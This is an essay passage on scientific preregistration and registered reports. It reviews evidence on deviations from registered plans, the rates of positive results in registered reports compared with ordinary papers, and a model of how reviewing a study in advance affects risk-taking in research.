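Plans registered in advance are now common in some fields. In a survey of experimental economists by Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (*Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans*, 2025), 86% had registered a study in advance at least once, though respondents disagreed about how detailed a plan should be.

Many preregistered papers depart from their plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Peter Clayson's team found that only 15 of 92 papers on brain recordings fully matched what the researchers had registered. Clayson attributes this more to haste than to dishonesty. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that more than two thirds of preregistered papers reported hypotheses that weren't in the plan. It also cites a study of 201 preregistered papers in the *PLOS* journals,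 in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan. Kasy and Spiess's reader treats every missing result as a bad one, but reviewers can't do this if they never read the plan.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no plan. The preregistered ones had much larger samples, averaging 960 participants instead of 537, but were about as likely to report significant results and found effects of about the same size. If plans had stopped much selective reporting, both should have been lower. The margins of error leave room for some benefit, and the researchers who registered plans may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed.

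Reminding researchers of their plans might reduce selective reporting. *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics* (Hoces de la Guardia, 2025) is a registered randomised trial of ways to get researchers to report the analyses they promised, using about 400 economics studies. Its results don't seem to have been published yet.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

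*Registered reports* go further by removing the author's reason to want a positive result. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. The author submits the research question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the author follows the plan. Authors may add unplanned analyses if they label them as such. Reviewers later check that the author kept to the plan and that the finished paper's conclusions follow from the evidence. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, note that editors can't reject the finished paper because of its results or reopen debate about its methods.

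Under this format, publication no longer depends on whether the result is significant, so authors have much less to gain from hunting for a significant one. But because they can publish even if the test fails, the significance threshold no longer discourages them from testing hopeless ideas. Reviewers have to screen those ideas out when they read the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

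Selective reporting is an obvious explanation, but there are others. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, perhaps because somebody doubts the original results, but leaving out direct replications raises the registered reports' figure only to 50%, according to the study's preprint. Researchers may also choose the format when they are unsure about a hypothesis, or when they expect a negative result that would otherwise be hard to publish. The two samples also came from different searches, and the search for ordinary papers required a phrase about testing a hypothesis.

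These differences could account for part of the gap, but they don't make 96% believable. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, the studies would have to detect 96% of real effects to reach that figure honestly, and psychologists often aim for 80%. If ordinary researchers got positive results 44% of the time and published all of them, they would have to publish fewer than one in 30 of their negative results to reach 96%. They could also reach it by adjusting their analyses or rewriting the hypothesis to fit the data, and the comparison can't show how much each practice contributed.

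Tsai, Cheng and colleagues found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science after matching papers by journal and year (*Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, 2026). Results supported the first hypothesis in 70% of registered reports and 86% of ordinary papers, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all hypotheses, results supported 54% in registered reports and 79% in ordinary papers. That gap is statistically significant, but there were only ten registered reports.

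Randomly assigning studies to the two formats would provide stronger evidence, but such experiments are rare in this field. A 2025 review, *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, found only five randomised experiments among 105 studies of broadly similar reforms.

### Does early review discourage risky research?

Registered reports may also change which questions researchers ask. Gross and Bergstrom, in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), assume that reviewers value a study by how much it changes what people believe. Before the results are in, reviewers have to guess the outcome from their own beliefs. Once they can see the results, they give credit to a researcher who correctly expected a surprise.

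Suppose a researcher is certain of two claims and can run a conclusive test of either. Reviewers give the first claim a 20% chance of being true and the second a 50% chance. In their main example, Gross and Bergstrom measure the value of a conclusive result by the square of the distance between the earlier belief and the truth. For the first claim, the value is 0.8², or 0.64, if the claim proves true and 0.2², or 0.04, if it proves false. Reviewers think the claim is much more likely to be false, so they expect a value of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16.

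| Reviewers' belief in the claim | Value reviewers expect from the plan | Value the researcher expects once reviewers see the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Researchers should propose the second study if they need approval in advance, and run the first if they will be judged on the results. When experiments aren't conclusive, some claims are too unpopular to be worth pursuing, because reviewers who are almost certain a claim is false will dismiss a positive result as a fluke.

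Early review also depends on whose beliefs the reviewers want to change. Suppose 70% of a field is sure there is no life on Mars and the other 30% is sure there is. Reviewers who consider only what they would learn see no value in a conclusive test, since each expects to be proved right. Reviewers who consider the whole field give the test an average value of 0.42, because each expects the other camp to change its mind. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that panel discussions help by showing reviewers where their colleagues disagree. A journal could also tell reviewers of registered reports to consider what the field would learn.

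The model compares questions of similar importance, but a small chance of curing a serious disease may be worth funding even if reviewers expect failure. It also treats each study as a single choice and leaves out competition for limited places. Gross and Bergstrom don't claim that more risk is better for science. If the reviewers' estimate of 20% is more accurate than the researcher's certainty, the first study is the worse investment.

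There is little direct evidence on whether registered reports have made research more cautious. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* (2025) cites work that found them about as novel and creative as ordinary papers. But that comparison can't include the risky studies that researchers never proposed, and many ordinary papers also began as grant proposals that reviewers judged in advance. The model may explain part of why registered reports have fewer positive results than ordinary papers. If reviewers of plans prefer hypotheses that seem as likely to be false as true, about half should fail.

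A journal that wants to keep rewarding surprising discoveries could still judge finished papers but require a study plan and check each paper against it. This would make it harder to manufacture a surprising result, though authors could still leave negative results unpublished.
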